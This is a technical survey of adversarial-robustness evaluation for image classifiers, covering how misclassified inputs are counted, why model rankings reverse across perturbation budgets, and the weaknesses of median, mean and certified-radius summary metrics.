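Models in real comparisons can differ a great deal in how many inputs they classify correctly. Clean accuracies in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* range from 66.3 to 94.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0 to 78.0 per cent on ImageNet. Excluding inputs that each model already gets wrong would double the score of the least accurate ImageNet model but raise the most accurate model's score by 28 per cent.

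One remedy is to test every model only on images that all of them classify correctly. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) does this to check whether an added network component changes the distance from an image to an error. It runs Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on 1,000 test images that all four of the approaches it compares classify correctly.

In the ten-image example, suppose that the image model A gets wrong is also one of the three that model B gets wrong. Seven images remain, and B withstands attacks at a budget of 8 on four of them, or 57.1 per cent. A's score depends on which two of its correctly classified images are removed. It is 71.4 per cent, higher than B's, if they are its two most fragile, but only 42.9 per cent if they are two of its most robust. The first case is more plausible, because an image that B gets wrong is probably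 hard for A too. The remedy would therefore probably put A ahead again.

But the ranking now depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose A withstands five of the seven images and B withstands four, and a third model is added that mislabels two of the images that A withstands and B does not. Five images remain, of which A withstands three and B still withstands four, so B now ranks above A although neither model has changed.

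The common set also shrinks as models are added, and it cannot contain more images than the least accurate model classifies correctly. For the eight ImageNet models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, it could contain at most 49 per cent of the images. A common set is adequate for narrow questions, such as whether a design change increases the distance to an error on images that both versions classify correctly. It is a poor basis for ranking models, because it excludes images that some models classify correctly and others do not. The distance-zero convention does not need a common set, because it already tests every model on the same N images.

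### Stable but wrong

A classifier that labels every image "truck" has a clean accuracy of 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, because the test set has equal numbers of images in each of its ten classes. No alteration changes the classifier's answer, so m(x) is infinite for every image and the margin-based share is 100 per cent at every budget. Excluding the images it gets wrong also gives 100 per cent, because it still labels every truck correctly after any alteration. Only the distance-zero convention puts the curve at 10 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing.

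Ordinary models also look more robust when their errors are stable, though the effect is smaller. At a budget of 8, the margin-based share of model A could be 50 or 60 per cent, depending on whether its one wrong prediction stays the same under changes of that size. Model B's could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, depending on how many of its three wrong predictions stay the same.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the prediction-change convention in an early comparison of networks. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear around the current image and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image, and they averaged this ratio over the whole test set, including images the network already misclassified. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet,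 the less accurate of the two networks measured as more robust.

| Network | Dataset | Test error | Average relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 |

The convention probably exaggerated these gaps but may not have created them. If the misclassified images had the same average distance as the rest, counting them as zero would cut CaffeNet's lead over GoogLeNet from about 40 per cent to about 20, and LeNet's lead on CIFAR-10 from about 30 per cent to about 15.

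Distance to a change of prediction is a reasonable measure of how stable a model's output is. It needs no correct labels, so researchers can compute it for unlabelled images. It doesn't measure whether the stable predictions are correct, so researchers comparing models also need clean accuracy.

### When the change alters the correct answer

All three conventions ignore the possibility that an alteration changes what the correct label is. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, take this possibility into account. They write h for the classifier and c for the function that gives the true label, and they sort definitions of an adversarial example x′ by what each one compares the new prediction with:

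- *Prediction change* requires h(x′) ≠ h(x), a different answer from the one that the classifier gave before.
- *Corrupted instance* requires h(x′) ≠ c(x), an answer that is wrong for the original input. This is the distance-zero convention.
- *Error region* requires h(x′) ≠ c(x′), an answer that is wrong for the altered input.

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if no permitted change to an input alters its true label. The prediction-change definition agrees with them if the classifier is also right on every original input.

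Diochnos and colleagues show how far the definitions can diverge by studying rules about random strings of bits, where distance is the number of bits flipped. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" when four particular bits are all 1, but that the classifier has learned to require those four and 36 others. It says "no" to almost every string and is wrong about one time in sixteen. The average distances are:

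| Definition | Average number of flips | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 20 | set all 40 bits to 1, so that the classifier says "yes" |
| Corrupted instance | 18.9 | the same, except that existing errors need no flips |
| Error region | 2 | set the four relevant bits to 1, so that "no" becomes wrong |

The figure of 20 comes from their formula for prediction-change robustness, |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the number of bits that the classifier's rule requires. The formula does not include the true rule, so a classifier can raise its score by requiring more irrelevant bits. Under the error-region definition, the average distance is at most one more than the number of bits in the shorter of the two rules, so it is at most five here.

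Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. Applying it to images would require a true label for every altered image, which usually means asking people. The choice of definition hardly matters at a budget such as 8/255, because a truck still looks like a truck. It matters more far along a robustness curve, where the budget can be large enough for an attacker to turn a truck into a convincing automobile. The distance-zero convention then counts the answer "automobile" as an error. A perfect classifier has infinite robustness under the error-region definition, but its distance-zero curve can still fall.

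They also mention a variant by Suggala and colleagues that subtracts the clean error rate from the error rate under attack. On distance-zero curves, this difference is ρ(0) − ρ(ε), the share of all images that the model gets right without the attack but wrong under it. At a budget of 8 this is 40 points for model A and 30 for model B, so B again looks better. The classifier that always answers "truck" gets a perfect score of zero because the attack never changes its answers.

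### What influential evaluations have done

Several well-known evaluations assign a distance of zero to inputs that the model already misclassifies. Carlini and Wagner do so when the attacker may pick the easiest wrong label. They also report attacks towards a randomly chosen wrong label. In those attacks, a misclassified image usually still needs some change, because the model's wrong label is seldom the chosen one.

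In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) state that they give misclassified originals a distance of 0 and failed attacks a distance of infinity, and report the median. Counting errors this way made little difference to their results, because all six models had clean accuracies between 96.9 and 99.1 per cent. Excluding errors would raise each robust accuracy by about 1 to 3 per cent of its value and would not change the models' ranking at the budgets they report.

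The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest between robust models and attacks, also scored each model by a median, over all the test images, of the smallest ℓ2 distance that any of the top five attacks found (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). If an attack failed, the organisers substituted a uniform grey image. The rules have no separate provision for images that a model already misclassifies, but the attacker's task was to find the closest image that the model classifies wrongly, which implies a distance of zero for these images.

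Two entrants describe the scoring in ways that fit the distance-zero reading. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which presents the winning defence, refers to the smallest distance at which a model fails to output correct labels. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which presents the runner-up among the targeted attacks, describes the attack score as a median over all 200 images and the top five models. Under this reading, a model that mislabelled more than half of the unaltered images would score zero, however robust it was on the rest.

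More recent work on minimum-norm attacks by Cinà and colleagues (2024) and Scionis and colleagues (2026) follows the same convention, with curves that start at clean accuracy.

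## Do model rankings reverse when the budget changes?

Rankings of real models do reverse when the budget changes, though less dramatically than some headline counts suggest. Models A and B, which cross at a budget of 9, are invented, so they don't show how often this happens. The reversals are large among models trained for different budgets or different norms. Among models tested in the norm they were trained for, the order at the reference budget is usually close to the order over the whole curve, and most pairs that switch order were nearly tied.

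### How many reversals are possible

In principle, the ranking of two models can reverse any number of times as the budget changes. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of positive budgets, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has lower error at every budget in the second.

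The proof uses points on a line, with label 0 on the left, label 1 on the right, and a gap between them. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 anywhere in the gap gets every point right. Classifier L switches at the left edge of the gap and classifier R at the right edge. A perturbation smaller than the gap can fool L only on the left-hand points, because every right-hand point is at least the width of the gap away from L's threshold. For the same reason, it can fool R only on the right-hand points. The two curves therefore depend on separate sets of points at these budgets, so whoever places the points can shape each curve freely.

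Suppose the aim is to put L ahead at budgets of 1 and 3, and R ahead at 2 and 4. Seven points are enough, with a gap from −4 to 4:

- Label 0: two points at −5.5 and two at −7.5. Their distances from L's threshold are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5.
- Label 1: one point at 4.5 and two at 6.5. Their distances from R's threshold are 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5.

| Budget | Points L still gets right | Points R still gets right | Ahead |
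|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | tie |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | L |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | R |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | L |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | R |

To add another reversal, the designer adds two more points that the current leader loses at a smaller budget than the other classifier does. (The printed proof reverses the roles of the two classifiers, which can be fixed by swapping their names.) The paper's main text states the result for any two disjoint sets of budgets, but the sets must be finite. For example, one classifier cannot lead at every rational budget while the other leads at every irrational budget, because neither curve ever rises.

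A single reversal can also be large. In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, one classifier has 50 per cent error at both ε and 2ε, while the other's error rises from 0 per cent at ε to 100 per cent at 2ε.

The theorem rules out the common shortcut of testing at a few budgets and assuming that the order holds in between. One model can rank above another at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 but below it at 3/255 and 6/255. However, the theorem is about classifiers with hand-placed thresholds. Trained networks learn from the same images, often by similar methods, so their distances may have much more in common. How often their curves cross has to be measured.

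### Reversals measured in 2020

Risse and colleagues tested five CIFAR-10 networks released by other researchers. One was trained normally, and another with adversarial training (AT), the method of Mądry and colleagues. A third, labelled KW after Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, was trained to reduce a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss. The other two used maximum margin regularisation (MMR), which pushes a network's decision boundaries away from the training images. One combined MMR with adversarial training, and the other, MMR-UNIV, applied it to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances at once. The table gives the error under ℓ∞ attack, so lower is better.

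| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| AT | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR + AT | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% |

AT ranks first of the five models at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. KW goes from third to first. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite, is 0.6 between the rankings at 1/255 and 4/255 and 0.3 between those at 1/255 and 8/255. With five models these correlations are rough, but all three budgets are within the range researchers ordinarily used for CIFAR-10.

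The reversal between AT and KW is too large to be sampling error on 10,000 test images. Attack error is a more serious possibility, because Risse and colleagues used PGD with the Foolbox library's default settings, a weak attack by later standards. For AT to be truly ahead at all three budgets, PGD would need to have missed KW's errors on at least 11 per cent of the images at 4/255 and 19 per cent at 8/255. That seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out from these figures alone. The one-point gap between AT and MMR-UNIV at 8/255 is much less reliable.

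These networks were also tiny, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by two fully connected layers. The best of them classified 27 per cent of images correctly at 8/255, whereas the best CIFAR-10 models in the 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues reach about 68 per cent. The table is good evidence that the curves of trained networks can cross at ordinary budgets, but not that the curves of current models do.

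*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* tested larger and more varied models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The next table gives its CIFAR-10 results under the basic iterative method, with median distances converted to units of 1/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (ensemble) | 94.1% | 2.0 | 12.2% |
| Res-56 (standard training) | 92.6% | 0.5 | 0.0% |
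| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 87.3% | 7.7 | 48.3% |
| RSE (random noise and averaging) | 86.1% | 4.6 | 23.5% |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 84.9% | 9.4 | 56.8% |
| JPEG (compresses the input) | 80.9% | 2.0 | 3.2% |
| DeepDefense (regularised training) | 79.7% | 0.3 | 0.0% |
| Convex (provable training) | 66.3% | 4.1 | 34.3% |

The models' ranking on clean images barely predicts their ranking at 8/255, with a rank correlation of −0.06. ADP, for example, leads Convex by 28 points with no perturbation but trails it by 22 at 8/255.

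Some reversals occur between two positive budgets. RSE has a larger median distance than Convex, so at a budget of 4.3/255, which lies between the two medians, RSE classifies more than half of the images correctly and Convex fewer than half. At 8/255, Convex is 11 points more accurate, so their curves must cross between these two budgets.

The robustness curves of PGD-AT and TRADES cross at least twice. PGD-AT is 2.4 points ahead on clean images, but TRADES is 8.5 points ahead at 8/255 and still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255). By 0.15 (about 38/255), PGD-AT is ahead again. The second crossing is well beyond the reference budget, so its importance depends on which budgets one thinks should count.

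The top position was stable among the benchmark's eight ImageNet models. FD, a network that combines adversarial training with layers that filter noise out of its internal features, was the most robust under every gradient-based ℓ∞ attack tested. It trailed several others on clean images, with 64.3 per cent accuracy against 78.0 for the standard network. Many of the 16 defences were weak ones that earlier attacks had already broken, included on purpose to see how they behaved under different kinds of attack. The reversal between PGD-AT and TRADES has more practical importance than one between two broken defences, because they were the two strongest CIFAR-10 models in the study.

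### Rankings at ten budgets in 2026

Scionis and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test, using AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranking the models at each one. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks across the budgets. Under ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, all 10 models moved by at least two. These counts exaggerate the instability because they don't reflect how close the models are in accuracy. At the ℓ2 reference budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2 and 65.8 per cent. The test used 1,000 images, so 17 more errors would move the top model in this group below the bottom one. On ImageNet, the three best models at the ℓ∞ reference budget of 4/255 are within 0.9 points of one another. Accuracies are also close together at both ends of the curves, where the attack succeeds on almost none of the images or almost all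 of them, so small differences there can produce large changes in rank.

The ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10 also mixes models trained for different norms. Of the 20 models, 12 were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, four against ℓ2, two against ℓ0, one against ℓ1, and one against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. The ℓ1 model, C8, is 14th at the ℓ2 reference budget but has the third-largest area under its curve. The model trained for three norms, C9, is 15th at the reference budget and seventh by area. The paper uses C9 and an ℓ∞ model, C19, to illustrate a crossing in ℓ2. C19 leads by 70.3 per cent to 58.9 at the reference budget, but C9 overtakes it at larger budgets.

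Readers can use the tables from Scionis and colleagues to compare the model ranking at the reference budget with the ranking by area under the whole curve, both measured with 12,000-query attack ensembles. The paper does not report rank correlations between budgets.

| Test | Number of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.99 |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | 10 | 0.92 |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | 10 | 0.98 |
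| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.80 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, without C8 and C9 | 18 | 0.97 |

Two models, C8 and C9, account for most of the disagreement in the ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10. Part of the agreement in the table is automatic, since the area includes the reference budget and the accuracies near it. Three models that rank at or near the bottom by either measure also raise the CIFAR-10 correlations. Removing those three lowers the ℓ2 correlation from 0.80 to 0.67, but removing C8 and C9 as well raises it to 0.94. Correlations between two separate budgets, especially a small one and a large one, would probably be lower than any of these.

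For ℓ∞, the norm used to train most of the models, the paper reports only one pair whose ranking reverses beyond the reference budget, and the reversal is substantial. On ImageNet, model I3 leads I1 by 54.1 to 45.3 per cent at 4/255, but I1 leads at larger budgets. Both models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so a mismatch between training and attack norms cannot explain the reversal.

The paper's tables imply more ℓ∞ crossings than this. Two models' curves must cross if one has higher accuracy at the reference budget and the other has the larger area, as happens in eight further pairs, four on each dataset. Either all of these crossings lie below the reference budget or the count of one is too low. The leads at the reference budget in these pairs are only 0.1 to 2.8 points, and four pairs is a small fraction of the more than 230 on each dataset. On this evidence, ranking models at one ℓ∞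 budget gives broadly the right order.

A ranking at a single budget is less reliable for identifying the best model. On CIFAR-10, C4 is the most accurate model at 8/255, with 67.9 per cent, but C6, third with 66.7, has the largest area under the robustness curve. On ImageNet, I3 leads at 4/255 but is fourth by area, behind I9, I10 and I4. Readers often consult a leaderboard to find the best model, but the top models differ so little that the choice of budget can determine which one ranks first.

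### Higher at the start, steeper afterwards

Two curves cross when the model that starts ahead loses accuracy faster. If both curves are roughly straight, the crossing is at

ε = (difference in clean accuracy) ÷ (difference in points lost per unit of budget)

In the 2020 benchmark, RSE starts 19.8 points ahead of Convex. By 8/255, RSE has lost 62.6 points and Convex has lost 32.0, an average of 7.8 and 4.0 points per 1/255. At these average rates, the gap closes by 3.8 points per 1/255, so Convex would overtake RSE at about 5.2/255, which is within the range of 4.3/255 to 8/255 that follows from the medians.

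Robustly trained models often have lower clean accuracy than models with standard training, and researchers usually treat this as a trade-off between two separate qualities. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, suggest instead that each kind of model is more robust than the other at some budgets. On this view, the trade-off is a crossing of the two models' robustness curves at a budget close to zero.

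The networks trained with a provable bound show the same pattern in both 2020 studies. KW in the study by Risse and colleagues and Convex in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* come from the same line of work by Wong and Kolter. When the budget rises from 1/255 to 8/255, KW's accuracy falls by 30 points and AT's by 54. A provable bound generally overstates the damage a real attack can do, so training against it tends to produce a network that is less accurate on clean images but loses accuracy more slowly as the budget grows.

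The difference can arise even between networks of the same size trained on the same perturbations. PGD-AT and TRADES both use a Wide ResNet-34-10 and a training budget of 8/255, but they minimise different losses. PGD-AT trains the network to label attacked images correctly. TRADES trains it to label clean images correctly and, through a separate term in the loss, to give similar outputs on clean and attacked versions of the same image.

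### The training budget

The clearest evidence about why rankings reverse comes from an experiment that varies only the training budget. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training at budgets up to 12/255, then attacked each with 20-step PGD at a range of test budgets. These are the accuracies of the four ResNet-18 networks for which the paper gives detailed figures.

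| Test budget | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 71.0% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| 6/255 | 35.3% | 50.3% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| 8/255 | 19.4% | 36.2% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| 10/255 | 9.6% | 24.4% | 39.6% | 45.7% |
| 12/255 | 4.3% | 15.5% | 31.2% | 39.3% |

The network trained at 4/255 is best at the smallest test budget, the one trained at 8/255 is best at the next, and the one trained at 12/255 is best from 6/255 upwards. Five of the six pairs of networks swap order between test budgets of 2/255 and 6/255. The ranking at a test budget of 12/255 is nearly the reverse of the ranking at 2/255 (rank correlation −0.8). The same five pairs also swap order among the larger WideResNet-28-10 networks, at test budgets between 2/255 and 8/255.

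A larger training budget makes the curve flatter. Between test budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 loses 9.7 points of accuracy for each additional 1/255, and the one trained at 12/255 loses 3.1. The model with the flatter curve also has lower accuracy at small budgets. Its accuracy under ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur is lower too, at 69.4 per cent compared with 82.0 for the ResNet-18 trained at 2/255.

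Sridhar and colleagues were surprised that the network trained at the largest budget was not the best at every smaller one, since its training had covered all the smaller changes too. They emphasise that clean accuracies were mostly similar, at around 85 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their own table. Extending a straight line through the 12/255 network's results at 4/255 and 2/255 gives about 77 per cent at budget zero. If the network's clean accuracy was near 85 per cent, it lost about 14 points by 2/255 and then only about 6 for each of the next few increases of 2/255. If it was nearer 77, the crossings are ordinary cases in which a network starts with lower accuracy and loses it more slowly.

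They also found that the best training budget was always above the test budget. For ResNet-18, the best defence against attacks at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6/255 was the network trained at 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 11/255 respectively. They recommend "overdesigning", or raising the training budget above the expected attack size until the error at that size starts to rise.

A developer who follows this advice to climb a leaderboard at 8/255 can end up with a model that is worse against small perturbations, which the leaderboard does not measure. The ResNet-18 trained at 12/255 scores 3.8 points higher at 8/255 than the one trained at 8/255, but 5.7 points lower at 2/255. For the WideResNet, the gain at 8/255 is only 1.0 point and the loss at 2/255 is 8.0 points. A stronger attack than 20-step PGD could reverse the one-point gain, but the larger gaps in the table are unlikely to disappear.

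Liang and colleagues cite this experiment to argue that a lead at one budget does not imply a lead at another, so their paper is not independent evidence of how common crossings are. The training budget also varies much more in this experiment than among the models on most leaderboards. Models ranked at 8/255 are often trained at 8/255, which removes one of the main causes of crossings and may help explain why the 2026 ℓ∞ rankings are so stable.

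### Boundaries just past the training budget

Training at a fixed budget rewards a network for answering correctly within that budget but doesn't directly reward robustness beyond it. A network could therefore score well by moving each decision boundary just far enough from the training images to exceed that budget. Its robustness curve would stay high up to the training budget and drop quickly afterwards. Model A has this shape, with half of its distances just past the usual budget of 8.

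Risse and colleagues looked for this effect in four networks trained with MMR + AT, each on a different dataset. The curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) both change slope at about 0.1, the ℓ∞ budget used in training, which they treat as a possible sign of overfitting to that budget. They note that a robustness curve can reveal this problem but not prevent it, whereas robust accuracy at 0.1 alone would not reveal it.

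The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from two networks and one training method. Risse and colleagues report no such change of slope for their other two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and the other on German traffic signs at 4/255. The CIFAR-10 networks of Sridhar and colleagues also show no sharp bend at the training budget. Their ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 loses 4.9 points of accuracy for each additional 1/255 just below that budget and 4.6 just above it. The one trained at 4/255 loses 6.8 points just below its budget and 7.6 just above it.

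One plausible explanation is that MNIST is easy enough for a network to be robust up to the training budget on nearly every image, so many distances fall just beyond it. On CIFAR-10, even a network trained at 8/255 fails on about half of the test images at that budget. Its distances are spread out on both sides of the budget, and the training budget changes the slope of the whole curve instead of bending it.

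Where a bend does occur, it is a defect only if real attackers might go slightly beyond the training budget.

### Training without one fixed budget

If a single training budget shapes the curve, an obvious response is to stop using one. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that a fixed budget is too small for some images and too large for others, because images differ in how ambiguous they are. A budget that is too small overall leaves the network fragile, and one that is too large reduces accuracy.

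Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, works with each image's own distance to an error. They call this distance the margin, and it is the same quantity as the minimal adversarial distance d(x). The aim is to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ J(x)

where the first sum runs over the images that the network currently classifies correctly and the second over those it gets wrong. J is an ordinary classification loss, β sets the balance between the two sums, and d_max is a distance beyond which an image needs no further improvement. For each correctly classified image, training proceeds as follows:

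1. Run PGD at a starting budget to find a damaging direction.
2. Search along that direction by repeated halving for the point where the network's answer changes. The distance to this point is an estimate of d(x).
3. If the distance is below d_max, adjust the network to lower its loss at that point.

Lowering the loss at the point where the network just begins to fail makes it more likely to give the correct label there, so the boundary moves away from the image. Ding and colleagues prove that this increases the distance to the boundary if the closest error is known exactly and the step size is suitable. In practice, they only estimate the closest error with PGD, and they use cross-entropy because the loss in the theorem made training unstable.

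MMA training rewards improvement anywhere along the curve up to d_max and gives no special weight to the budget at which a benchmark measures accuracy. With d_max set to 12, moving an image's distance from 9 to 12 lowers the first sum in the MMA objective by 3 but does not change robust accuracy at 8. Moving an image from 3 to 6 lowers the sum by the same amount, although that image still fails at 8.

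Ding and colleagues report that MMA training gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training when averaged over a range of budgets, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In individual settings, they describe its performance as matching that of the best network trained with a carefully chosen fixed budget. The benefit is mainly that one network does well at several budgets, and that the result is less sensitive to d_max than ordinary adversarial training is to ε. Robustness curves can still cross, because a network trained for one budget can be ahead near that budget and behind elsewhere.

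Another approach is to keep adversarial training but make it work at larger budgets, as Addepalli and colleagues set out to do in 2022. Scionis and colleagues list the resulting CIFAR-10 model as C1 and an older adversarially trained model as C18. At 8/255, the two are practically tied, with C1 at 51.2 per cent and C18 at 51.5, but the area under C1's whole ℓ∞ curve is 11 per cent larger. The area does not show at which budgets C1 gains its advantage, but a method designed for large perturbations would be expected to gain it at budgets above 8/255, which a benchmark fixed at 8/255 does not measure.

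## What is lost when the curve is reduced to one number?

A leaderboard needs a single number for each model, and researchers who reject accuracy at one budget have proposed several replacements. These can rank models in conflicting orders, just as accuracy at two different budgets can. In the ten-image example, model A ranks first by median distance (8 versus 6), but model B ranks first by mean distance (9 versus 7).

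### The median

The median distance is the budget at which the robustness curve passes 50 per cent, so it gives only one point on the curve, just as robust accuracy at 8/255 does. Model A's curve is at 50 per cent from 7 to 9 and model B's from 5 to 7. The usual convention takes the middle of each range as the median, which gives 8 for model A and 6 for model B.

Ranking two models by their medians ranks them by accuracy at the budgets between the two medians. At 7, for example, model A classifies 50 per cent of the images correctly and model B 40 per cent. Nobody chooses that budget, because it depends on how robust the models are. The two strongest CIFAR-10 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* had medians of 7.7 and 9.4, so comparing their medians was close to comparing them at 8/255. The best models of 2026 classify two thirds of the images correctly at 8/255, so their medians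 are above that budget.

The median's main advantage is that it tolerates failed attacks. Schott and colleagues count a failed attack as an infinite distance, so a single failure would make the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. The Adversarial Vision Challenge substituted a grey image for a failed attack, and if that image is further away than the median, its exact distance doesn't affect the score.

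The same tolerance makes the median easy to exploit. A developer could ignore four of the ten images and train the model to reach a distance of 12 on the other six. The median would then be 12, better than A's or B's, with a clean accuracy of 60 per cent. The least accurate ImageNet model in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* has a clean accuracy of 49.0 per cent, so its median would be zero, however robust it became on the images it already classifies correctly.

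### The mean

The mean distance depends on every image, and it equals the area under the whole robustness curve. An image counts as robust at every budget below its distance and at no budget from there on, so

d(x) = ∫₀^∞ 1[d(x) > ε] dε

where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging both sides over the N test images gives

(1/N) Σ d(x) = ∫₀^∞ (1/N) Σ 1[d(x) > ε] dε = ∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε

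Model A's distances add up to 70, so their mean is 7. The flat sections of its curve have areas of 3.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, which also add up to 7.

The difference between two means is therefore the area where one curve lies above the other, minus the area where it lies below. Model A's curve is higher up to the crossing at 9, and the area between the curves there is 1.6. Beyond the crossing, model B's curve is higher and the area is 3.6, so model B's mean is larger by 2.

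A few very robust images can determine the result. Four images contribute 75 of the 90 units in model B's total. If the most robust of them had a distance of 5 instead of 25, the two models would tie. If that image had a distance of 125, B's mean would rise to 19, but its median would still be 6.

This also makes the mean sensitive to attack failures. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images has the same distribution of distances as model A, but the attack misses the closest error on ten images and returns a distance of 110 instead of 10 for each. The mean rises from 7 to 8, or 14 per cent, but no point on the curve moves by more than one percentage point.

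### What happened when a field optimised a mean

Research on randomised smoothing shows what can happen when a mean becomes the standard measure of progress. A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, has an ordinary network label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an ℓ2 size below

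R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius, a guaranteed lower bound on the minimal distance of a correctly classified image. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over the test set, with zero for every image that the classifier gets wrong.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They prove that a classifier that gives every image the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR. In practice, testers don't know the exact probability p that the network gives the chosen answer on a noisy copy of an image, so they estimate a lower bound from N noisy copies. If the answer never changes, more copies allow a larger radius. The paper's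 example, with two equally common classes and noise level σ = 1, compares a constant classifier with one whose underlying network is right on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the 90 per cent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies, N, grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. At the customary 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8, so the constant classifier scores about 1.9, while the other classifier cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. The constant classifier scores higher even though it is wrong on half of the images and the other is right on all of them.

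The formula for R also gives far more weight to progress on easy images than to progress on hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with p below one half on its correct label adds nothing to the average, so a small improvement on it has no effect.

Training methods that score well on ACR show this bias. Sun and colleagues compared several of them with plain training on noisy images, using CIFAR-10. These methods had more images with p close to 1, but also more with p close to 0, and lower clean accuracy. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS had the highest ACR, 0.76, compared with 0.56 for plain training. The average size of the training gradient, a rough measure of an image's influence on the network, was 4.28 times as large for easy images as for hard ones under CAT-RS, but only 0.45 times as large under plain training.

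They then deliberately optimised for ACR by discarding hard images partway through training, sampling easy ones more often, and choosing noise that pushed p on the easy images still closer to 1. This produced the highest ACR reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. They also surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised the underlying network and claimed a new best result, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

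This is strong evidence that a model can gain a high mean by neglecting hard images, but weaker evidence that ACR led researchers to design such methods, since they trained on other objectives and used ACR only for evaluation. Part of the problem is specific to smoothing, where the radius grows very steeply as p approaches 1. But the constant classifier is a problem for any mean distance, because its distance is infinite on every image of the class it predicts.

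Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of p instead. Because R rises with p, this is nearly the same as reporting a certified robustness curve with a stretched horizontal axis.

### Areas over a chosen range

Measuring the area under the curve only from 0 to an upper limit E keeps a few large distances from dominating the result. This area is the mean of min(d(x), E), so every image with a distance above E counts as if its distance were E. The choice of E can then change which model ranks higher, much as the choice of a single budget can. In the ten-image example, model A has the larger area for any E below 13.75, and model B for any E above it.

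Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, also correct for unequal starting accuracy. Their measure for the range from ε₀ to ε₁ is

R = (area under the curve from ε₀ to ε₁) ÷ (accuracy at ε₀ × (ε₁ − ε₀))

A value of 1 means accuracy does not fall anywhere in the range. The table gives the formula's values for models A and B with ε₀ = 0.

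| Upper limit (in 1/255) | Area, A | Area, B | R, A | R, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
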